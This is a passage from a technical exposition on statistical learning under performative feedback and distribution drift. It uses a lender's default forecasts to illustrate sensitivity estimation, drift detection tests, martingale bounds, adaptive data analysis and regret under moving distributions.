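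The precision the lender needs depends on how it will use the estimate. Since β and γ are equal for the lender, retraining converges if ε is below 1. Assuming a linear reaction, the first experiment's upper limit of 0.62 is enough to establish convergence, even though the same data cannot show that borrowers react at all. Limiting the risk difference between stable and optimal forecasts requires a more precise estimate, because the limit, (L_zε)²/(2γ), is 0.01 at ε = 0.2 but almost 0.1 at ε = 0.62. A bound should use the upper confidence limit for ε, and the chance that the true value exceeds this limit adds to the bound's failure probability δ.

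The estimate of ε also depends on how long the experiment runs. If only half of the borrowers' reaction appears in the first year, a one-year experiment will give an estimate of about 0.1.

### Many features and many parameters

The lender's problem is unusually easy because a single number, the default rate, describes the whole distribution. When the data have many features, the Wasserstein distance between samples collected under two models can overstate the shift, because even two samples from the same distribution are far apart by chance.

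If ten features are uniformly distributed over a ten-dimensional unit cube, balls of radius 0.426 around 1,000 sampled points cover at most half of the cube, because each ball has a volume of about 0.0005. At least half of the population's mass is therefore more than 0.426 from every sampled point, so the Wasserstein distance between the sample and its own population is at least 0.21. Two independent samples are, on average, at least that far apart. A lender comparing two models 0.1 apart would typically estimate a sensitivity of 2 or more, even if nobody had reacted to either model. With a million points per sample, the same argument gives a lower bound of 0.11 on the distance. Halving that bound takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data.

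Tracking only a few statistics, such as the default rate and average income, can underestimate the shift. If a statistic changes by at most 1 per unit change in the data, the shift in its mean is a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance. The distance is the largest such shift over all statistics that meet this condition. In the earlier example of borrowers who clean up their payment records, the overall default rate stays the same. But 50 of the 200 records change, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.25 if a change of record counts as a distance of 1.

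A lower bound can show that people react, but a generalisation guarantee needs an upper bound, which requires an assumption about the form of the reaction. Miller and colleagues assume that deploying θ moves every data point by the same vector, Mθ, where M is an unknown matrix. The Wasserstein distance between the distributions under θ and θ′ is then the length of M(θ − θ′), because moving every point by that vector turns one distribution into the other, and shifting the mean that far requires moving points at least that distance on average. The sensitivity is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. To estimate M, they deploy randomly drawn models, record one data point under each, and fit a least-squares regression of the data on the parameters. The sample must grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters plus the number of data dimensions, which is far slower than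 the exponential growth above.

The assumed form may be wrong. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023) gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², to which an analyst fits a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. With forecasts drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the fitted slope converges to μ + 0.75η, but the true sensitivity is the curve's steepest slope, μ + 2η. If μ is 0.1 and η is 0.2, the estimate converges to 0.25 when the true sensitivity is 0.5. More data will make the estimate look more certain without correcting this error.

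Not every result requires ε. Some bounds use the response rate m/n instead. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) perturb the deployed policy to estimate how the data's probability density responds, which they need for confidence regions.

### Testing for any reaction at all

A test of whether people react requires less data than a precise estimate. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss and use a chi-squared test to compare the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome occurs at rates a₀ and a₁, and s is their sum, their formula for the number of cases needed per group at the 5% significance level is

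N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / (2(a₁ − a₀)²).

For the lender, the formula gives 46 borrowers per forecast when the forecasts are 0 and 1, and about 4,400 when they are 0.2 and 0.3. Samples of these sizes would miss a real reaction about half the time, because the formula sets the expected test statistic equal to the significance threshold. Detecting a real reaction four times out of five takes roughly twice as many borrowers.

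Gower-Winter and Krempl also applied the test to data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items on the page at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but the test found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. The test assumes that the reaction is the same across the feature space. If a high forecast makes some borrowers default and prompts just as many others to save, the two groups that the test compares can have identical default rates.

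*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD). It looks for changes in the mix of cases that arrive, not in their outcomes, and works in three stages.

1. The detector replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It divides the range of one feature into bands and assigns them the labels 0 and 1 alternately. After a set number of cases, 1,000 by default, it swaps all the labels and starts a new trial. Plotted against time, the labels form a checkerboard.
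2. Within each trial, it compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 and calculates how much more or less common each class has become. It records these changes separately for correctly and incorrectly predicted cases.
3. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two sets of numbers, checks whether the two sets of changes differ. The detector reports performative drift if the p-value is below 0.01.

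If correct predictions attract more cases of the same kind, the density of cases will rise wherever the pattern is right, and the rise will move when the labels swap. Drift caused by something other than deployment should not follow the swaps.

In simulations of 100,000 cases, CB-PDD detected strong feedback reliably, and longer trials helped because the feedback had more time to build up. Without feedback, it raised false alarms in 0 to 20% of runs, depending on the settings. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this promising, but a threshold of 0.01 should produce far fewer false alarms. They also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. CB-PDD detected it almost perfectly in the water-quality and loan data, except when it was weakest, but failed completely on the credit-card data, where only 0.17% of cases belonged to the rarer class.

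The researchers compared CB-PDD with two standard drift detectors. ADWIN, which monitors the features, outperformed CB-PDD when paired with a classifier that caused feedback, but it cannot distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with other causes. DDM, which monitors a model's errors, detected no drift because the feedback made the classifier more accurate in these simulations.

CB-PDD has to be used early. Detection worsened when that same classifier handled even a quarter of the cases, because it soon drove the data to a stable state with no drift left to detect. The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions, and it shows only whether deployment shifts the data, without estimating ε.

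Exogenous drift can still cause detection errors. CB-PDD missed much of the feedback when sudden changes came more often than the labels swapped. It did better with gradual drift in the simulations, but Gower-Winter and colleagues describe how it can fail there too. If a cluster of cases drifts from one band into the next before a trial ends, the detector counts the movement as a response to its labels. This can cause a false alarm or cancel out real feedback. A lender might run into this if each trial lasted a month and one type of borrower applied mainly in alternate months, so that the seasonal pattern coincided with the swaps. Swapping the labels at random times would make such a coincidence less likely, but the published tests all use a fixed schedule.

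## Bounding sampling error when each sample depends on the past

When an operator retrains on its own users' data, each new observation depends on earlier ones through the models deployed in the meantime. The bound has one term for drift between rounds and another for sampling error. The dependence between observations may increase the sampling error, depending on when the learner chooses its models.

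### Models fixed before the next observation

Suppose one observation z_t arrives in each of n rounds, and call everything observed before round t the history. Assume, as Zaichyk does, that the history settles both the model θ_t and the distribution Q_t, and that z_t is then a draw from Q_t. People may already be reacting to θ_t, in which case Q_t is D(θ_t). Let

e_t = ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − R(θ_t, Q_t).

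Given the history, θ_t and Q_t are constants, so the expected loss on z_t is R(θ_t, Q_t) by definition. The expected value of e_t is therefore zero, which makes e_t a martingale difference. The terms can still depend on one another, since a run of defaults may change the lender's forecast, which in turn affects later defaults. But no history makes the expected value of the next term positive or negative, so high and low losses still cancel.

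The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality makes this precise. The textbook *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* proves it by applying Hoeffding's lemma one round at a time. For losses between 0 and 1, the argument is as follows.

1. Given the history, e_t lies in an interval of length 1, from −R(θ_t, Q_t) to 1 − R(θ_t, Q_t). Hoeffding's lemma then gives E[exp(λe_t) | history] ≤ exp(λ²/8) for every λ > 0.
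2. Let S_n = e₁ + … + e_n. The history before round n settles S_{n−1}, so E[exp(λS_n)] ≤ exp(λ²/8) E[exp(λS_{n−1})]. Repeating this for every round gives E[exp(λS_n)] ≤ exp(nλ²/8). With independent data, this step would multiply n separate expectations. Conditioning on the history does the same job.
3. Markov's inequality gives P(S_n ≥ nt) ≤ exp(nλ²/8 − λnt), which is lowest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Repeating the argument for −e_t covers deviations in the other direction.

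With L̂ for the average recorded loss, the result is

P(|L̂ − (1/n) Σ R(θ_t, Q_t)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

This is Hoeffding's bound for independent data, so the margin for n = 1,000 and 95% confidence is again 0.043. If Q_t = D(θ_t), the operator has estimated the average performative risk of its deployed models without knowing the sensitivity ε.

Some versions of the inequality give a margin twice as wide. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) states it for differences with fixed endpoints. Here the endpoints move with R(θ_t, Q_t), and the only fixed endpoints guaranteed to contain every e_t are −1 and 1, which raise the margin to 0.086. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (2026) derives a version whose endpoints may depend on the history, which the 0.043 margin requires. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in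 the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a variant that covers all later sample sizes at once, so an operator that starts checking its average after 1,000 rounds can keep checking indefinitely with the same margin and 95% confidence.

The order of events matters. If the lender sets θ_t equal to the outcome y_t before recording the loss, it records a loss of zero in every round, even though a forecast of 0 or 1 has a risk of at least 0.3 at any default probability between 0.3 and 0.5.

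The margin also depends on which risk is being estimated. In the earlier example of 100 households whose ten members all default or all repay, the first member's outcome determines the other nine. If the lender processes borrowers one at a time, the 0.043 margin is valid for all 1,000, but nine-tenths of the risks it covers are for borrowers with a relative whose outcome is already known. For the risk on a new household, the sample has only 100 independent terms, so the margin is 0.136.

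### When the losses vary little

Azuma–Hoeffding allows for the largest variance that losses between 0 and 1 can have. Freedman's inequality uses the actual variance, and Tropp (2011), in *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales*, describes it as the martingale counterpart of Bernstein's inequality for independent data. Suppose that |e_t| never exceeds a, and that the variances of the e_t, each calculated given the history, add up to at most b². In the form used by *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021), with probability at least 1 − δ,

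e₁ + … + e_n ≤ (2/3) a ln(1/δ) + b √(2 ln(1/δ)).

If a classifier's error probability never exceeds 2% in any round, each variance is at most 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so b² is 19.6 for n = 1,000. With a = 1 and δ = 0.025 for each direction, Freedman's inequality gives a margin of 0.0145, a third of the Azuma–Hoeffding figure. At the largest possible variance, 0.25 per round, the margin is 0.045, slightly worse than Azuma–Hoeffding. The operator has to justify b before seeing the data. To choose b afterwards, the operator must divide δ among the values it might have chosen.

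### From a sequence of models to one

So far the bounds concern the average risk of a sequence of models. When the distribution is fixed, they also yield a guarantee for one model, an approach that Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, applied to arbitrary online algorithms. If the loss is convex in θ, the model θ̄ whose parameters are the average of θ₁, …, θ_n satisfies

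R(θ̄, Q) ≤ (1/n) Σ R(θ_t, Q) ≤ L̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The bound contains no measure of the model class's flexibility, because the learner never scores a model on data used to choose it. The first inequality can fail if each round has its own distribution Q_t, because an average of risks on different distributions need not bound any model's risk on one of them.

### Choosing a model with hindsight

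Once the stream ends, the learner often wants to pick the model that fits all of it best. That choice depends on the same observations used to score the model, so the learner again needs a bound that holds for every candidate at once.

Dependence on past samples causes no difficulty for finite classes. For each fixed θ, ℓ(z_t; θ) − R(θ, Q_t) is a martingale difference, so a union bound over 1,000 candidates gives the same 0.073 as before. Each candidate's risk here refers to the data that the deployed models produced, not the data the candidate would have produced if deployed.

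For infinite classes, the classical proof exchanged each example with a ghost partner at random. In a stream, an exchange in round 3 changes the history, and with it the distributions from round 4 onwards. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, handle this by replacing the sample with a binary tree of examples. At each node a coin toss σ_t decides which branch to follow, so the example at step t depends on the earlier tosses. The sequential Rademacher complexity is

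Radₙˢᵉ𐞥 = sup over trees E[ sup over θ of (1/n) Σ σ_t ℓ(z_t(σ₁, …, σ_{t−1}); θ) ].

The expected largest gap in the class is at most twice the sequential complexity, whatever the form of dependence. A matching lower bound shows that the gap vanishes for every process only if the sequential complexity tends to zero. If all the nodes at each level of the tree hold the same example, the tree is an ordinary sample and the sequential complexity equals the ordinary complexity.

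Suppose a lender wants a cutoff θ on a credit score x between 0 and 1, and predicts default when x ≤ θ. This class of thresholds has VC dimension 1 because thresholds can label any single score either way, but can never assign repayment to the lower of two scores and default to the higher. With 1,000 independent borrowers, the class's complexity term is of order √(1/1,000), or about 0.03.

Now suppose the lender searches for the cutoff by choosing whom to lend to. It first lends to someone with a score of 1/2. If that borrower defaults, the cutoff must be at least 1/2, so the next loan goes to someone with a score of 3/4. If the borrower repays, the next loan goes to someone with a score of 1/4. The lender keeps halving the remaining interval in this way. If the score is in fact worthless and every borrower defaults with probability 1/2, some cutoff still fits every outcome so far. The best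 cutoff in hindsight therefore has an empirical risk of 0, but its true risk in every round was 0.5. This gap of 0.5 does not shrink as the number of loans grows.

The lender would have discovered the problem by applying the martingale bound. If it had fixed a cutoff before each loan and recorded whether that cutoff predicted the outcome, it would have found that the predictions were wrong about half the time.

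For binary classification, the Littlestone dimension replaces the VC dimension. It is the depth of the largest tree in which, for every path, some model fits the labels. It is infinite for thresholds. Rakhlin and colleagues use it to characterise online learnability, which means that a learner can make regret per round vanish on any sequence of data, where regret compares the learner with the best fixed model on the data that arrived. Dawid and Tewari (2020), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, prove that a class is learnable under every dependent process exactly when it is online learnable. A learning guarantee for thresholds must therefore restrict the dependence.

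Several restrictions help. If scores are whole numbers from 300 to 850, there are only 552 distinct cutoffs, so the finite-class margin is 0.071 for 1,000 loans. Rakhlin and colleagues note that replacing the step with a ramp of limited slope also makes the class learnable.

A third approach assumes that no round concentrates on too narrow a range of features. A sequence is σ-smooth if the density of each round's features is at most 1/σ times that of a reference distribution. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) proves that regret is then nearly as low as the error rates for independent data, even if an adversary picks each distribution after seeing the past. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives the bound √(n · VC · log(n/σ)). If the lender drew each borrower from at least 1% of the score range, σ would be 0.01, and the formula would give about 107 excess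 errors in 1,000 loans. The assumption is doubtful when borrowers know the cutoff, because many may end up with exactly the score they need. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) allows strongly dependent data if the learner has an approximate simulator of the process, but most of its results exclude adversarially chosen labels, which smoothed learning permits.

### Fresh data in every round

Sequential complexity is not needed when the learner can collect a new batch in each round. Suppose the history determines Q_t and, given that history, the batch in round t consists of n independent draws from Q_t. The classical bound then applies to that batch. If the bound fails with probability at most δ/T for every possible history, it also fails with probability at most δ/T overall. By a union bound, which does not need the rounds to be independent, the chance of any failure over T rounds is at most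 δ.

The margin of error grows slowly with the number of rounds. For the linear predictors considered earlier, with 1,000 examples per batch, it rises from 0.10 for one round to 0.12 for 20 rounds and 0.125 for 100. The data required grows much faster, in proportion to the number of rounds, so 100 rounds take 100,000 examples. If the number of rounds is open-ended, the learner can allow round t a failure probability of δ/(t(t + 1)), which adds up to at most δ over all rounds.

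Sampling the same 1,000 customers every round does not give fresh samples, because the current model was fitted to their earlier behaviour. Each guarantee also covers only the distribution that round's batch was drawn from. Deploying the newly fitted model may shift the data again, so showing that repeated retraining converges requires a separate argument.

### Asking one sample many questions

When fresh data are too expensive, analysts reuse an old sample. The data then stay fixed, but each new question depends on answers computed from them. The theory of adaptive data analysis covers this case. It assumes n independent draws from a fixed population P and an analyst who asks k questions. Each question is a function with values between 0 and 1, such as the loss of a candidate model, and the analyst wants to estimate its average over P to within α.

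Two rounds of questions are enough to make accuracy on the sample misleading. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each have 400 yes-or-no features, and the features and default are all independent fair coin tosses. The analyst first asks how each feature correlates with default, then builds a classifier in which every feature votes in the direction of its sample correlation. The classifier will be right for about 69% of the sample but only 50% of the population. Splitting the sample solves this problem. If 500 borrowers supply the correlations and the other 500 test the classifier, the test accuracy will be within about 6 points of 50%, with 95% confidence.

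Liu, Qu and colleagues ran a similar two-round analysis with 400 attributes in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2024), and splitting the data gave the lowest error. In an analysis with 400 successive rounds, splitting leaves little data for each round, and adding Gaussian noise to the answers reduced the error instead.

The table gives the order of the sample size needed in each case, with a numerical value for a million questions and α = 0.05. The figures omit constants and, in the adaptive cases, logarithmic factors.

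| Questions and method | Sample size | k = 1,000,000, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, sample averages | log k/α² | 5,500 |
| Adaptive, sample averages or a fresh block for each question | k/α² | 400 million |
| Adaptive, averages with added noise | √k/α² | 400,000 |
| Adaptive, linked blocks that correct one another | √k/α + 1/α² | 20,400 |

Noise helps because it limits what the answers reveal about individual examples, and so how closely later questions can be fitted to the sample's quirks. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork and colleagues developed this idea using differential privacy, which requires that changing one example barely alters the probability of any output. They proved that conclusions reached under differential privacy carry over to the population. In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), Bassily,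 Nissim and colleagues gave bounds that also cover risk-minimisation questions, where the answer is the best-fitting model.

The √k/α² in the table is the sample size n needed to keep both the sampling error and the added noise within about α. Answering k questions at privacy level η, where smaller is stricter, takes noise of about √k/(nη) per answer. The standard argument uses η of about α to keep sample averages within about α of the population's. The noise is then about √k/(nα), which is at most α when n is at least about √k/α².

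In *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (November 2026), Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues removed a factor of 1/α from the term that grows with k, and verified the result in Lean. Their method divides the sample into blocks and answers each question with a weighted average over the first block. It compares neighbouring blocks privately and adjusts their weights when they disagree, except in the last block, where the weights stay equal. Later blocks need stricter privacy but are involved in fewer corrections, so they need not be larger. The method has to release k answers only from the first block, where it can use a looser privacy level, and this accounts for the √k/α term.

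When the set of possible examples is unrestricted, this matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Those factors matter in practice because the bound includes an unspecified power of ln(2k/(αδ)), and this logarithm is about 20 in the table's example with δ = 0.05. If the power were 2, the sample size would be over 8 million.

For fixed accuracy, efficient randomised methods can answer about n² adaptive questions from a sample of size n. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method fail after roughly n log n questions. Both results assume the worst possible analyst, and ordinary retraining may overfit far less.

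Data from a deployed system may also violate the assumption that the examples in the reused sample are independent. In *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) allow correlated examples but restrict the analyst to questions whose averages would be accurate on a new sample. Even when those averages are as reliable as with independent data, methods that add noise can answer only about n questions from n correlated examples in the worst case, compared with about n² from n independent ones.

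This theory assumes that asking a question doesn't change the population. Zaichyk makes the same point in distinguishing adaptive data analysis from performative feedback. The sample sizes above therefore don't account for any rise in the lender's risk once borrowers react to its forecast.

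## Adding the cost of a moving distribution

Old data reduce sampling error, but they come from distributions that may have changed since. When the change is exogenous, a learner can limit the error this adds by choosing how far back its data go. When the learner causes the change, its updates also determine how fast the distribution changes.

### How much of the past to use

Suppose one independent example arrives per round, and the learner wants a model for the next round. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, measure drift by the discrepancy between two distributions, which is the largest difference in risk for any model in the class:

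disc(Q, Q′) = sup over θ of |R(θ, Q) − R(θ, Q′)|.

Earlier work used the L₁ distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all possible examples. If a bank gives all its branches new numbers, the L₁ distance between old and new records reaches its maximum of 2, but the discrepancy is zero if no model in the class uses the branch number.

The classical proof already covers independent examples from r different distributions, but it bounds a model's average risk over those distributions. To get a bound for the next round, Mohri and Muñoz Medina add the average discrepancy between the next distribution and the r past ones. If consecutive distributions are at most Δ apart, an example from k rounds earlier contributes at most kΔ, and the average over the window is (r + 1)Δ/2. Excess risk includes this error twice, once for the chosen model and once for the best one. For a class with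 VC dimension d, the excess risk is therefore at most about

√(d/r) + rΔ,

leaving out constants. The sum is smallest at r = (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3), where it equals about 1.9(dΔ)^(1/3). With d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is about 630 rounds. Sampling then contributes 0.126 and drift 0.063, for a total of 0.19. A window of 100 rounds would give 0.33, and a window of 5,000 would give 0.54.

More rounds do not reduce this error, because the learner already discards data older than 630 rounds. Halving the error requires drift eight times slower or eight times as many examples per round. If the class has a Rademacher complexity of √(d/r), the explicit bound that Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove, including constants, is 0.54 at 95% confidence, with a window of about 1,800 rounds.

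Peter Bartlett introduced this model of drift in 1992, using a limit on the L₁ distance between consecutive distributions. Philip Long later proved that an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3) is achievable, and Rakesh Barve and Long showed that no method can improve on this rate in general.

These methods require Δ to be known in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) remove that requirement in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example. At each window size r, it finds the largest difference, over all models in the class, between the average loss on the last r examples and on the last 2r. If the difference is at most four times the sampling margin, the algorithm doubles the window and repeats the comparison. Otherwise it stops at r, because sampling noise alone is unlikely to produce a difference that large.

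The algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, even though it does not estimate the drift, which is often impossible with only one example per distribution. This bound measures drift by the largest distance between the current distribution and any other in the window, which can be much smaller than the sum of the steps. For example, a default rate that alternates between 30% and 31% moves by 0.01 every round, so its steps add up to 10 over 1,000 rounds. But no past distribution is more than 0.01 from the current one, so the learner can safely use them all. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove a matching lower bound for classification, up to constants.

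The drawback of this adaptivity is a large constant in the guarantee, which starts from 21 times the sampling margin. Even the 0.043 margin for a single model and 1,000 examples would become 0.9. The algorithm also has to find the class's largest difference in loss at every doubling, which is computationally hard for many classes.

Both analyses assume independent examples, so they do not cover most learners that retrain on data they have influenced. For a finite class and a window length fixed in advance, the martingale argument works without this assumption. It gives the same sampling margin as for independent examples, and the drift term is added as before.

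### A budget for total movement

A limit on every step is too strict if the distribution is usually still but occasionally jumps. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) instead uses a variation budget V_T, which caps the sum, over T rounds, of the largest change in any model's risk from one round to the next. The paper compares the learner with an oracle that uses the best model for each round's distribution, so regret here is the cumulative excess risk defined earlier.

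Their method takes an algorithm that competes well with the best fixed model and restarts it every B rounds. If that algorithm has regret G(B) over B rounds, the total regret is at most

(T/B) · G(B) + 2B · V_T,

with T/B rounded up. The second term is the cost of comparing with one fixed model within each block. If risks move by a total of v during a block, the model that was best at its start is never more than 2v worse than the current best. Over B rounds this costs at most 2Bv, and the values of v for all blocks add up to at most V_T.

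When G(B) is of order √B, the best block length gives regret of order V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3). The average regret per round is then of order (V_T/T)^(1/3). This is the same cube root as in the window bound, with the average movement per round, V_T/T, in place of Δ. The table gives the rates that Besbes and colleagues prove to be the best possible, with values for T = 10,000 and V_T = 1 that leave out constants.

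| Risk as a function of the model | What the learner observes | Regret without drift | Regret with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Noisy gradient | √T = 100 | V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) = 464 |
| Strongly convex | Noisy gradient | log T = 9 | √(V_T T) = 100 |
| Strongly convex | Noisy risk | √T = 100 | V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) = 464 |

If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret of every method. If it grows more slowly, restarting brings the average regret per round to zero.

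In a footnote, Besbes and colleagues extend their analysis to risks that change in response to the learner's past choices, as long as the total change stays within the budget. The result therefore covers some endogenous drift. However, a low cumulative excess risk does not show that the learner is close to a performatively optimal model, and applying the result requires knowing how much movement the learner's own updates will cause.

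### How far a learner's own updates move the data

By sensitivity, replacing θ_t with θ_{t+1} moves the distribution by at most ε‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖ in Wasserstein distance, and any fixed model's risk changes by at most L_z times that amount. The total movement is therefore at most ε times the length of the path the parameters follow.

When the learner knows each distribution exactly and εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining step is at most εβ/γ times as long as the one before. If the first step has length s, the steps form a geometric series, and the distribution moves by at most

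εs / (1 − εβ/γ)

in total, however many rounds follow. For the lender with a base default rate of 0.3, the first step is from 0 to 0.3 and εβ/γ is 0.2, so the limit is 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 = 0.075. The default rate does move by exactly that much, from 30% to 37.5%. Spread over 1,000 rounds, the average drift is only 0.000075 per round.

Sampling noise keeps the forecast and the true default rate moving for as long as the sample size stays the same. Suppose the lender fits each new forecast to the default rate among 1,000 fresh borrowers. Near the stable forecast, that rate has a standard error of 0.0153, so the forecast moves by an average of about 0.016 per round. The true default rate then moves by about 0.0032 per round, or 3.2 in total over 1,000 rounds, which is more than 40 times the total without noise.

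The lender can slow the movement by taking larger samples, but the average step shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. If the sample grows in proportion to t², where t is the round number, the steps shrink like 1/t and their total still grows without limit over unlimited rounds. Even this schedule would require a million times as many borrowers in round 1,000 as in round 1.

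Old data can still be useful when the path is long. The lender's true default rate stays between 36.6% and 38.4% in almost every round because the noise moves it back and forth around the stable value. A bound that adds up the steps would include a total movement of 3.2, while a bound based on the largest distance within the window would include less than 0.02.

### When both kinds of drift occur

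Exogenous drift moves the stable model itself, so a learner that retrains is chasing a moving target. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, study a learner that observes one example at a time and takes a gradient step of size η after each. They allow the distribution to depend on both the time and the current model. Let τ be the distance that the stable model moves per round and σ² the variance of the gradient. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, the expected squared distance between the learner's model and the stable model is at most a constant times

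ησ²/g + (τ/(gη))², where g = γ − εβ.

Large steps make the model follow the noise, while small steps make it lag behind the target. Feedback makes both problems worse because it reduces g. With the best step size, the typical distance from the target is proportional to τ^(1/3), again a cube root.

For example, suppose the lender's base rate rises by 0.0001 with each borrower. The stable forecast then rises by 0.000125, and g is 1.6. A step size of about 0.0028 gives the smallest bound on the distance between the forecast and the stable one, about 0.05 up to the constant.

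Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, separate the two kinds of drift by treating each round's data as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t.

A share α_t of the data comes from a distribution P_t that does not depend on the deployed model but may change over time, while the rest reacts to the model as before. Each round of exact retraining multiplies the distance to that round's stable model by at most (1 − α_t)εβ/γ, so the data that do not react to the model make retraining more stable. For example, if β = γ and ε = 1.5, the factor is 1.5 when all the data react, and the usual convergence guarantee fails. If only half of the data react, the factor falls to 0.75.

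Lee and Zrnic define stability regret as the learner's total performative risk minus that of the sequence of stable models. Let q be the largest value of (1 − α_t)εβ/γ, and suppose it is below 1. If e_t is the distance to the stable model in round t, and that model then moves by m_t, the next distance is at most q·e_t + m_t. Adding these inequalities over all rounds shows that the distances sum to at most (e₁ + Σ m_t)/(1 − q). If the performative risk changes by at most L per unit change in the model, then

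stability regret ≤ L(e₁ + Σ m_t)/(1 − q).

The stable model moves further when P_t changes quickly, when α_t is large or when α_t fluctuates. The bound on the regret doesn't depend on the number of rounds T if there is no exogenous change, but it grows in proportion to T if the changes are large in every round.

In the second case, retraining can be worse than keeping a fixed forecast. Suppose half of the lender's borrowers ignore its forecast, and their default rate alternates between 20% in good seasons and 40% in bad ones. The other half react as before, with default probability 0.3 + 0.2θ. A lender that retrains every season uses a forecast fitted to the previous season, so it ends up forecasting a default rate of 37.9% in good seasons, when 28.8% of borrowers default, and 28.8% in bad seasons, when 37.9% do. Its average performative risk is 0.228, compared with 0.222 for a lender that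 always forecasts one third.

Lee and Zrnic tested retraining in a simulation based on credit records for 30,000 people. Simulated applicants changed some of their features to improve their scores, while an exogenous group followed its own distribution regardless of the model. When the researchers redrew the exogenous group's average features at random every round, regret was lower if the group's share of the data shrank quickly. When they kept the group's distribution fixed, regret was lower if its share shrank slowly, and lowest if the group made up all of the data throughout.

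Sampling adds another term to the regret bound. If the learner collects a batch of size proportional to t^r before the t-th deployment and takes many gradient steps on it, the added term is of order Σ t^(−r/2). This sum stays finite only if r exceeds 2, which matches the sample growth that the lender needed above. If the learner instead deploys a new model after every example, Lee and Zrnic can prove that average regret vanishes only by assuming that the stable model's movements shrink faster than 1/t. They don't know whether the method itself needs this condition or only their proof does.

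Lee and Zrnic also compare the learner with the sequence of performatively optimal models. For this comparison, the learner must deliberately vary the models it deploys, and the performative risk must be convex. In each round, one algorithm deploys two slightly different models, each to half of the population, and moves towards the better one. With k parameters, its regret bound is of order k√T(1 + path length), where the path length is the total distance the optimal models move. If that distance is √T or more, the bound grows at least in proportion to T. Lee and Zrnic do not prove lower bounds, so better rates may be possible.

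### A drift budget for one-step-ahead risk

Zaichyk considers a different error: the gap between the average loss L̂ that an operator records and the one-step-ahead risk R⁺, which evaluates each model on the next round's distribution. Her bound on the expected gap is of order

T^(−1/2) + C_T/T,

plus a remainder that depends on the size of the learner's actions. The drift budget C_T uses the Fisher–Rao distance, which measures how easily data can reveal a change from one distribution to another. It does not depend on the units of the data or on how the analyst parameterises the distributions.

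Suppose the possible distributions form a smooth family p_s, indexed by a number s. The Fisher information I(s) is the expected square of the derivative of ln p_s(z) with respect to s. It is large when a small change in s noticeably changes the data. The Fisher–Rao distance between two members of the family is the integral of √I(s) from one to the other. With several parameters, it is the length of the shortest path between them, measured in the same way.

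For a default probability p, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), and the distance between p and p′ is 2|arcsin √p − arcsin √p′|. A rise from 30% to 36% gives a distance of 0.128. A rise from 1% to 7% gives 0.335, because a six-point rise is much easier to detect when defaults are rare. The Wasserstein distance is 0.06 in both cases.

Zaichyk splits each round's movement into two parts:

C_T = Σ (exo_t + w · endo_t).

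Here exo_t is the distance the distribution would have moved if the learner had taken no action, endo_t is, to a first approximation, the additional movement due to its action, and w is a fixed weight. The split depends on what counts as no action. Suppose the lender's action is its forecast, so that no action means forecasting zero. A lender that keeps its forecast at the stable value of 0.375 does not move its data. Under these definitions, though, every round still has an exogenous movement from a default rate of 37.5% back to 30%, and an endogenous movement up again. With w = 1, this adds 0.32 to the budget per round. Defining the action as the change in the forecast removes the problem.

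The proof of the upper bound has three steps.

1. The recorded average differs from the models' average risk on the current distributions only by martingale noise. If each loss has sub-Gaussian noise with parameter σ, which limits how heavy its tails can be, the expected difference is at most √(2π)σ/√T.
2. As the distribution moves, the rate at which a fixed model's risk changes is the covariance between its loss and the derivative of ln p_s(z). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of the loss times √I(s). The risk therefore changes by at most the largest standard deviation along the path times the Fisher–Rao distance.
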